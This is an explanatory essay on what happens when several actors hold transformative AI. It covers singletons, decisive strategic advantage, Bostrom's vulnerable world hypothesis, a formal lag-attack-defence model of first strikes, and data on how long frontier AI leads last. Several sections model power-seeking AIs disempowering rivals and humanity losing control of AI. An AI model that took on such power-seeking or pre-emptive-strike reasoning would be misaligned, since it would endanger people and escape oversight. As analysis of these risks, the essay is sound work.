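# When many actors hold the same transformative technology: coordination, conflict and whether power must be concentrated first

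## The problem of many holders

The problem of many holders arises when several states, companies or people have the same transformative technology and want different things from it. In current debate the technology is usually very advanced AI. Most AI safety research concerns systems that fail to do what people want. If engineers solved that problem and achieved intent alignment, each AI system would try to do whatever its operator wanted, and the remaining conflicts would be between holders.

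An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this case ends badly. People who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, so they will probably build systems that obey them. If AI then improves gradually, the first project will struggle to carry out a pivotal act, meaning one drastic action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. It would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch the world for new ones, and the attempt could escalate to nuclear war. So the capability spreads until some holder orders its AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack.

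The essay likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The game is played only once, because the winner leaves no one to retaliate, and the number of players keeps growing. A handful of governments might survive such a standoff for a while, as nine nuclear states have so far. The essay offers no formal model or data to support this argument and invites readers to refute it. After discussion, its forecast changed to one in which the first holders probably see the danger and attempt a pivotal act despite the risk.

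Other work supports the narrower claim that alignment leaves a large problem unsolved. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), people in control of an aligned AI strong enough to dominate humanity would have unparalleled power, and could use it to seize control covertly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that harm can occur without bad intent, since systems that each meet their specification perfectly can still produce instability together. For example, if two rival governments each tell their AI to keep pace with the other's weapons, the arms race speeds up even though both systems do as they are told.

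The whole case assumes intent alignment, which nobody has secured yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a contest between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, the contest may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The third danger would mean that intent alignment had failed. The other two make it more likely, because competitors in a hurry have reason to cut corners on safety, so rivalry between holders can undermine the control that makes them holders.

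### Allies, opponents and destroyers

A transformative capability lets whoever has it change the world as much as a state can, or more. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to use the capability at will. Paying customers of an AI company are not holders, because the company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, so someone who has downloaded it can use it without the developer's permission. If such models became transformative, the number of holders would jump from a few to as many as could afford the hardware.

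An ally is a holder who shares a particular vision of the future and will work with others to achieve it. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, partners in the wartime bomb project, jointly called for international control of atomic energy, although only the United States had bombs at the time.

An opponent rejects the vision but wants the world to survive. The term also covers actors who could become holders later. The Soviet Union was an opponent of the United States throughout the Cold War, and each side could restrain the other with threats because each had cities and citizens it wanted to protect.

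A destroyer is an actor that would cause mass destruction even at great cost to itself. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay on possible routes to world domination, describes a hypothetical terrorist group with a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. Threatening to retaliate against cities would not deter people who value neither their own lives nor those of their compatriots.

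"Ally" and "opponent" are relative terms. Two governments may work together against pandemics and still disagree about who should govern a disputed territory. A destroyer threatens every vision, so allies and opponents share at least an interest in stopping it. The line between opponents and destroyers can blur, however. One of the attackers in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* wants to rule, and is willing to rebuild civilisation from the ruins in order to move first. That attacker is strictly an opponent, but for the victims there would be little difference from a destroyer.

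### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

Scholars of international relations call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two or several centres of power. Writers on AI often call any world with more than one centre multipolar, a looser usage that the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists beside the strict one. The looser sense suits the problem of many holders, because even with only two rivals, neither can overrule the other.

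The number of holders also depends on what one counts. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, counts superintelligent AIs that seek power for themselves. If AIs are intent-aligned, so that they try to do what their operators want, the number of AIs is a poor guide to the number of holders, because a government with a thousand obedient systems is still one holder.

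"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can stop anyone, inside or outside, from endangering or displacing it, and it can decide the most important matters in the area it rules, such as taxation and who gets which territory (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed almost undetectable. It could even be a moral code, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else would benefit from joining and the code spread to the whole world.

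A singleton is therefore a broader concept than world government, and it also differs from unipolarity. After 1991 the United States was the only superpower, but it could not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. A treaty among many holders could amount to a singleton if its members could reliably enforce it against everyone, including themselves.

On Bostrom's account, any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding arms races or a rush to colonise space that used up its resources. The drawback is that a bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the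 historical growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is real, but it is weak grounds for predicting that a singleton will follow. He also noted that surveillance technology would help a singleton form, while cryptography could hinder some kinds.

One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts a lead as decisive only if its owner could plausibly bring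 itself to use it. In the first years of the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers urged a preventive strike. Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. On the stricter definition, the United States therefore had no decisive advantage, regardless of its military capability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a technical lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own, with equipment that was better but not unfathomably so. The war shows that a modest technical lead can wreck an army. It is weaker evidence that such a lead would let a country rule the world, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left its government in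 power.

According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a period in which AI rapidly shifts nations' relative power has three possible stable outcomes: a unipolar world, a multipolar world or existential catastrophe. The argument is that several groups are unlikely to gain a decisive advantage one after another without one of them using it to make its position permanent.

### From the atomic bomb to AI

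Governments first faced a version of the problem in 1945. The American, British and Canadian declaration of that November rested on three propositions: atomic weapons brought destruction of a new order, no adequate military defence existed, and no nation could keep a monopoly. The third was the most disputed. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) replied to those who thought other nations could not acquire American know-how. They argued that the basic science was worldwide, that the industry needed was the same one nations were building to raise living standards, and that the incentive to catch up was overwhelming.

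The officials who forwarded that report were less sure about the timing, and seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could arm itself within five years. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb in 1949. The consultants' plan, a chapter of which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, called for an international agency to own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium. It became the basis of the American proposal known as the Baruch Plan.

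Forty years later, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler took up the question for advanced AI and molecular assemblers, hypothetical devices that would build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. He expected some "leading force", probably an organisation under government control, to develop assemblers first. He thought a balance of power would not hold afterwards. Countries had survived technological lags of several years, but with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. He did not trust a ban either, because inspectors could never rule out "some hacker in a basement".

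He argued that the democracies should keep the lead and use the time to build active shields, automated defences that protect without threatening. He admitted that this meant living with a greater concentration of power than any in history, and wanted checks and balances and public scrutiny to contain it. Yet he hoped for a plural future, and changed the old slogan "one world, or none" to "many worlds, or none". Both sides of the later debate can cite these chapters in their support.

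Mark Gubrud put more weight on arms control in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He concluded that assemblers would ultimately require an integrated international security system. Bostrom cited Gubrud's work on arms races when he extended the concept of the singleton to any technology. AI became the main example in the following decade. Much of the early theory predicted that one AI project would leap ahead of all the others. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, is among those who now think several powers are more likely.

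### One holder, two holders, thousands

A single holder must decide what to do with the capability, whether to share it and whether to stop others from getting it. Everyone else depends on those decisions, but no rival can punish the holder or force it to move early.

When a second actor holds the technology, the two must bargain and may fear each other. Drexler compared two equal powers to gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn. Their strength is balanced, but the one who shoots first removes the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 10 to each side, a first strike on a rival that holds back is worth 8, a war in which both strike is worth 2, and being attacked while holding back is worth 0. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival. But a holder that thinks its rival will attack with probability q expects 10(1 − q) from waiting and 8(1 − q) + 2q from attacking,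 so attacking is better once q exceeds one half. If a successful first strike is worth 9.5, that threshold falls to one fifth.

Above 10, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma described in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, and attacking is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to stay peaceful. Much therefore depends on what holders want. A holder content with a share of a very rich future has less reason to strike than one who wants all of it. AI also makes q hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, so two sides may disagree about their relative strength and both go to war expecting to win.

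More holders mean more relationships to keep peaceful. Two holders form one pair, nine form 36 and twenty form 190. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which language models played war games, gives a small experimental hint of the effect. In the two-player baseline, both sides attacked in the same period in 27 of 52 wars. With more players, 51 of 65 wars had at least two simultaneous attackers. Part of the rise occurs simply because extra players give attacks more chances to coincide, and language models in a game are a loose stand-in for governments.

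With thousands of holders, rare individuals matter. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would be a destroyer, and that holders are a random draw from the population. Among nine holders, the chance of at least one destroyer is about one in 11,000. Among 10,000 it is nearly 10%, and among a million it is close to certainty. Real holders are not a random draw, and a destroyer might not succeed, but the risk fairly clearly rises with the number of holders. A treaty or credible threat that restrains the typical holder can still fail to stop a rare destroyer, a worry that Bostrom later developed in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

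As of December 2026, a few companies hold the most advanced AI. The strongest public models come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger systems that they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Governments mostly support these companies rather than run frontier projects themselves, though in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the same pattern held once AI became transformative, the first holders would be a few companies or the governments able to commandeer them, and anyone with enough hardware could follow within months unless somebody stopped the spread.

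## When the first holder can shut out the others

The first holder of a transformative capability may be able to use its lead to keep everyone else out permanently. This depends on how soon the others would catch up, how long an attack on them would take and how quickly they could build a defence. A week's lead may be enough if the attack takes a day, but even six months is of little use if it takes three years.

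Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a formal model of this contest, called the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Its actors are power-seeking AIs, but the arithmetic is the same for a government or company with an obedient AI. The assumptions about behaviour fit governments and companies less well, because in the simplest version every actor attacks or defends as soon as possible, while a cabinet might well hesitate.

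### The race between attack and defence

The model has two actors, a leader and a laggard, and four lengths of time:

- takeoff time (TT), from the creation of an actor's AI until that AI is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence;
- lag time (LT), from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the laggard's;
- attack time (AT), which an actor needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
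- defence time (DT), which it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. A finished defence stops every attack.

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike at TT + AT. The laggard starts LT later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins outright if its strike comes first:

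TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

AT < LT + DT

A slow takeoff doesn't help the laggard, because it delays the defence by exactly as much as the strike. Equivalently, the leader wins if its lead is longer than AT − DT, which is how much longer an attack takes than a defence. If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 30, a lead of 31 days is enough, and if both take the same time, any lead is enough.

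The laggard could try to strike first, but its lag is a disadvantage here too. Its attack succeeds only if the lag plus the time the attack takes is less than the time the leader needs to defend itself (LT + AT < DT). With a lag of 90 days and an attack that takes 10, the laggard wins only if the leader needs more than 100 days.

The leader's head start stays the same through takeoff only if both sides' takeoffs take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints needed to align an AI might make it slightly less capable than an unaligned one. If a careful leader needs nine months for its takeoff and a careless rival needs six, the leader loses three months of its lead.

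Bostrom thought that the shape of the takeoff mattered as well. In an example from *Superintelligence*, one project leads another by six months. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI mostly improves itself. In the simple model this makes no difference, because an attack always works on an undefended rival and never works on a defended one, regardless of their relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape matters again once the odds of winning depend on relative strength. In war they usually do, so the irrelevance of takeoff shape looks more like a feature of the simplest version of the model than a finding about AI.

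The model takes its all-or-nothing defence from cybersecurity, where a patch can close a hole for good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against using the model for a conflict between AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. The same caution applies to wars between states. The inequality is useful for seeing which durations matter and in which direction, but it is a poor basis for forecasts.

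### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so anyone who uses the model has to guess. The rougher of two methods needs only a guess about their order. The leader is sure to win if the lag alone, or the defence time alone, is longer than the attack time. That covers four of the six possible orderings. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and defences about half as long as attacks. That person's probabilities might look like this:

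| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The four certain cases add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader also wins when the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence alone but less time than the two combined. If the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by one day.

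The two rows with the longest lags contribute 0.90 of that 0.92. The result therefore mostly reflects the assumption that lags last months and attacks last days. Someone who expected attacks to take years would fill in the table very differently.

The other method gives each duration a probability distribution. If the three are independent and normally distributed, LT + DT − AT is normal too, and the leader's chance of winning is the chance that this quantity is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, shown here with means first and standard deviations in brackets:

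| Lag | Attack | Defence | LT + DT − AT | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | About 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | About 0.003 |

In the bottom row, the leader succeeds only if the outcome is nearly three standard deviations better than expected. Its chance is so small largely because the spreads are narrow, which implies that someone can predict the lag to within a few days. If the lag's standard deviation is 10, the leader's chance rises to about 13%.

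Under the model, developers could also protect the laggard by finding and patching weaknesses in its systems before those systems are in use, which gives it a head start. Limiting everyone's resources can work too, if it slows attacks and defences without changing the lag. In the case of a 100-day attack, a 50-day defence and a 51-day lag, a 50% slowdown raises the attack time to 150 days and the defence time to 75. The laggard is now ready on day 126 and survives.

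This remedy fails if defence takes as long as attack, because there is then no gap between them to lengthen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence often takes longer, at least in cyber conflict when neither side has invested much. Conversely, if better AI halves the time that both attack and defence take, the lead that a holder needs falls from 50 days to 25. Drexler's fear that a lag of one day could be fatal is an extreme case of this.

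### Whether the leader would attack

A leader that could win might still hold back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it compare the value of victory (V), of a failed attack (F) and of not attacking (N). If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

In other words, the leader attacks when its odds of success, p to 1 − p, are better than the ratio of what it would lose by failing (N − F) to what it would gain by winning (V − N). A leader that puts its chances at 0.92 has odds of 11.5 to 1, so deterring it requires that the loss from failure be at least 11.5 times the gain from victory. If it would lose nothing by failing, any chance of success is enough for it to attack.

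They expect victory to be worth far more than restraint, because a rival left alone can get in the way and may one day overtake the leader. A failed attack should be somewhat worse than restraint, since the victim may retaliate or stop trading. Given this ranking, leaders usually attack unless failure would do them great harm. But if a leader is content with a share of the future, victory is worth only a little more than restraint (V − N is small), and a modest penalty for failure is enough to deter an attack.

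The laggard's choice is simpler. It would lose everything if attacked without a defence, so it should defend even if the defence will probably be late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach this result by assuming that defence costs almost nothing. A country that had to give up much of its economic growth to protect itself against an unlikely attack would face a harder choice.

In a further version, either side may attack, defend or do neither. They find that the leader still tends to attack, and the laggard still tends to defend for fear that the leader will strike first. The finding depends on their view that a failed attack leaves the leader about as well off as a successful defence would, because both end in a hostile standoff. That is hard to accept when the rival has nuclear weapons, because the failed attacker could lose its cities.

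### Not knowing who leads, and having many rivals

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know who is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an actor that is certain of a six-month gap but gives itself only an even chance of being the leader. Its attack is less likely to succeed than a confident leader's, and another actor is more likely to attack first, while it is undefended. Defence is therefore more attractive to it than to a confident leader.

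Whether uncertainty about who is ahead deters an attack depends on how likely a laggard's defence is to be ready in time. Suppose victory is worth 100, coexistence 60 and destruction 0, and the rival is preparing an attack. An actor that knows it is ahead gets 100 by attacking and 60 by defending, so it attacks. If it has an even chance of being behind, attacking is worth only 50 on average. Defending is worth 57 if a laggard's defence is ready in time nine times out of ten, and 45 if it is ready only half the time. Defending is the better choice when that chance is above two in three.

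When defences tend to come late, uncertainty does not stop the leader from attacking, and it may even produce a new attacker. In the half-the-time case, a laggard that knew it was behind would defend, because its own attack would come too late to help. If it thought it might be ahead, it would do better to gamble on a strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping rivals uncertain about each other's capabilities, but that advice is sound only if defences are reasonably quick. It also relies on their assumption that rivals cannot bargain. Political scientists often find that accurate information about relative strength helps states settle without a war.

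More rivals make the case for defence stronger. A would-be sole holder has to beat every one of them, so each rival adds another inequality that must favour the leader. The leader must also divide its resources among the attacks, so each one takes longer, and more rivals could attack it in the meantime. If the contests are independent, a leader with a 0.92 chance of beating one rival has a 0.66 chance of beating five and a 0.43 chance of beating ten. The contests may not be independent, because a single flaw could defeat all the rivals if they run similar software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a varied population of AIs to be harder to defeat.

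These results concern a holder that wants to survive and rule. Having many holders gives much less protection against one that wants to destroy, because it does not need to beat everyone or survive its own attack.

### When waiting is too dangerous

The model treats all attacks alike. Some AI safety writers have tried to work out which kinds of weapons would make it necessary for a first holder to stop its rivals from getting the capability at all. They argue that pre-emption is necessary if at least one way of fighting favours either offence or intelligence and an attacker can prepare it cheaply or quietly.

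A way of fighting favours offence if attacking successfully is easier than defending. If defence is just as easy, a holder can let its rivals catch up and still protect itself. A way of fighting favours intelligence if being a little cleverer makes up for having far fewer resources. Suppose two AIs command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150. If the weaker AI needs only a few extra drones to make the fight even, humans with many slightly weaker AIs could contain the strongest one. But even a small lead in intelligence may be decisive if no realistic number of extra drones would be enough.

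How much a weapon costs and how easily it can be hidden determine whether anything short of pre-emption would work. Nuclear weapons strongly favour offence, since no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. But building them takes scarce material and large, visible plants, so other countries have a chance to notice and stop a programme. This is partly why so few states have them. If a small team could build an equally destructive weapon unnoticed, other countries would have no time for inspections or sanctions.

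In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a weapon that favours offence makes defence slow compared with attack. A quiet weapon puts the laggard at a further disadvantage. The model assumes that the laggard starts to defend itself as soon as it can, but a laggard that does not know what is coming may start much later or prepare for the wrong thing.

The argument's next step is that such a weapon almost certainly exists. An attacker can choose any way of fighting, while a defender has to be ready for all of them, so the conflict as a whole favours offence if even one front does. If there are 20 possible fronts and each has an independent 5% chance of favouring offence, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A clever attacker could likewise pick the field where intelligence counts most and use what it won there to gain resources for the others.

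New technology also keeps changing how actors can attack one another. Armoured knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. If each new generation of AI makes new weapons possible within months, whether a world that is safe this year stays safe next year will again depend on luck.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this reasoning poorly. Russia had far more resources than Ukraine and could choose between attacks by land, air, sea and computer network, yet it failed to overrun the country. An attacker can also succeed on one front and still lose the war, as Germany did in the First World War even though its submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping.

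One could reply that Russia's nuclear weapons were enough to annihilate Ukraine, but that Russia wanted to take the country, not destroy it. There may also be a selection effect. Lopsided contests end quickly or never begin, so the wars people remember are the evenly matched ones.

The weakest-front argument is strong for a holder who wants to destroy the world but much weaker for one who wants to rule it. Most holders who want to rule the world also want its cities, factories and people, and many of the easiest attacks would ruin these. For such a holder, a front counts only if winning there would decide the conflict and leave something worth having. If the chance that a front qualifies is 1% rather than 5%, the chance of finding at least one among 20 falls from 64% to 18%. These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely a front is to qualify.

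Even if no front favours intelligence, a capable holder could earn money with better products, buy more chips and factories, and strike only when it also has an advantage in resources. Its attack time would then be years, so it would need a lead of years.

### How long leads last now

No AI system yet gives its owner the power this argument depends on, but the current gaps between developers are the best available evidence of how long the first holder might remain the only one.

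AI models rarely stay the most capable for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the research group Epoch AI's index of overall capability for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Companies can stay ahead for longer than individual models, because a company that replaces its own leading model keeps its lead.

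The scores are close. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed 47 days later with 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores were also close in November. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tied at 62.

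Open-weight models are further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or better score to the release of each open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

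Other measurements mostly give longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and proprietary models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that open and closed models can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
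| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's average comes from its capability index. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported the estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models. The last two rows, from *How far behind are open models?*, suggest that open models look better on tests whose questions are public. Developers may be training on those or similar questions, in which case the figure from private tests is closer to the truth.

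The lag may also be growing. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* described a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese and Western models. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. American companies had also made it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own, a practice called distillation.

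All these figures probably understate how long a first holder would be alone. They start from a model's public release, and, as Raschka points out, a company may have had the same capability in private before that. If it had used a model internally for three months, a public lag of 93 days would become a lag of about half a year. Downloading a model is also not enough to make someone a holder, because they need the hardware to run it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, calls for at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

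### What such leads would allow

A lead is long enough if it exceeds the attack time minus the defence time. The next table applies this rule to leads of seven weeks, three months and nine months, using hypothetical attack and defence times. Seven weeks is the median stay at the top, a rough proxy for the gap between the leading companies. Three months is the latest open-weight lag, and nine months is a high estimate of that lag.

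| Attack takes | Defence takes | Lead needed | 7 weeks | 3 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 weeks | Any | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 10 weeks | 2 weeks | Over 8 weeks | Too short | Enough | Enough |
| 6 months | 1 month | Over 5 months | Too short | Too short | Enough |
| 2 years | 6 months | Over 18 months | Too short | Too short | Too short |

An attack carried out entirely in software might belong in the top row. One that needs new factories or a robot army belongs nearer the bottom, unless AI speeds up construction enormously. In the ten-week case, the leading company could shut out everyone waiting for open weights, but not its closest competitors. The result would be a small group of companies that could not get rid of one another but could jointly keep everyone else out. Given how close the top companies are, that seems at least as likely as a single winner.

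For human holders, attack time includes the time it takes to notice the lead, agree on a strike and give the order. A government that takes a year to decide cannot use a three-month lead, however fast its weapons are. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never ordered a strike to stop others from getting the bomb. An AI that acted for itself could skip most of these steps, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model suits such systems better than it suits governments.

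Caution also uses up a lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian rivals. The researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The model at least shows what form an answer would take. A leader that wants to keep the option of shutting out its rivals can pause for the length of its lead minus (AT − DT). A leader that only wants to be safe from them needs its own defences ready before its rivals can attack, which takes a much smaller lead and sometimes none.

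Falling costs limit how long a leader can wait before acting. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year over five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

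At the average rate of decline, a capability that cost $1 billion a year to run would cost about $77 million after one year and $6 million after two. A few governments and very large companies could pay $1 billion a year, but many thousands of firms could pay $6 million, so a leader that waited two years could face thousands of rivals. However, benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, and a follower would still need to train a model or obtain a copy.

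## Holders who want destruction, and defence against them

Most firms that could pay $6 million a year for a transformative capability would want to stay in business. Threats and bargains work on holders like these because they have something to lose, but not on holders who want destruction. A capability that thousands of firms can afford could also reach someone who wants destruction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

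Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known account of this danger. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn holds a black one and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

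Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

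The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

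A member of the apocalyptic residual who gets the capability becomes a destroyer. Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where some glass, metal and a battery were enough. In that world, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should not publish. If a government had banned nuclear physics, groups of physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess why.

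In Bostrom's scenario, once the secret of making nuclear weapons from materials such as glass and batteries was out, some people would have destroyed cities from hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. In his optimistic version, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people who kept banned materials. In the pessimistic version, societies would have broken up into factions that fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

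He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less damage each use has to do for the total to be devastating. If anyone could build a bomb that destroyed a city, devastation would still take hundreds of attackers, but among billions of people there might well be hundreds. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions, one team would be enough.

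Bostrom's other types do not require anyone to want destruction. In Type 2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as Drexler's two gunmen do. In Type 2b, many people each do a little harm, and the total is devastating. Global warming would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In Type 0, the technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning users cause disaster by accident.

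Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to find anything that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He also shows how a vulnerable world could look safe. His example is a planet with deserts of magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and would then discover that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the deserts alight.

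### The chance of at least one destroyer

Suppose that a share d of possible holders are destroyers, and that the actual holders are a random draw of N. Each holder is not a destroyer with probability 1 − d, so the chance that none of them is a destroyer is (1 − d)^N. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^N

When N × d is well below one, this is roughly N × d. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he gives no data for this figure, so the table also shows rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

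| Holders | d = 1 in 10 million | d = 1 in a million | d = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When the number of holders is somewhere between ten and a hundred million, the danger can be slight or overwhelming depending on the exact value of d. At either extreme, the exact value hardly matters.

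These figures equal the chance of catastrophe only if one destroyer is enough and always succeeds. If each destroyer has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of catastrophe with a million holders at Bostrom's rate falls from 63% to 9.5%. If devastation takes 300 destroyers, a million holders would be very unlikely to include enough, because the expected number is one. It would take hundreds of millions of holders to make 300 destroyers likely.

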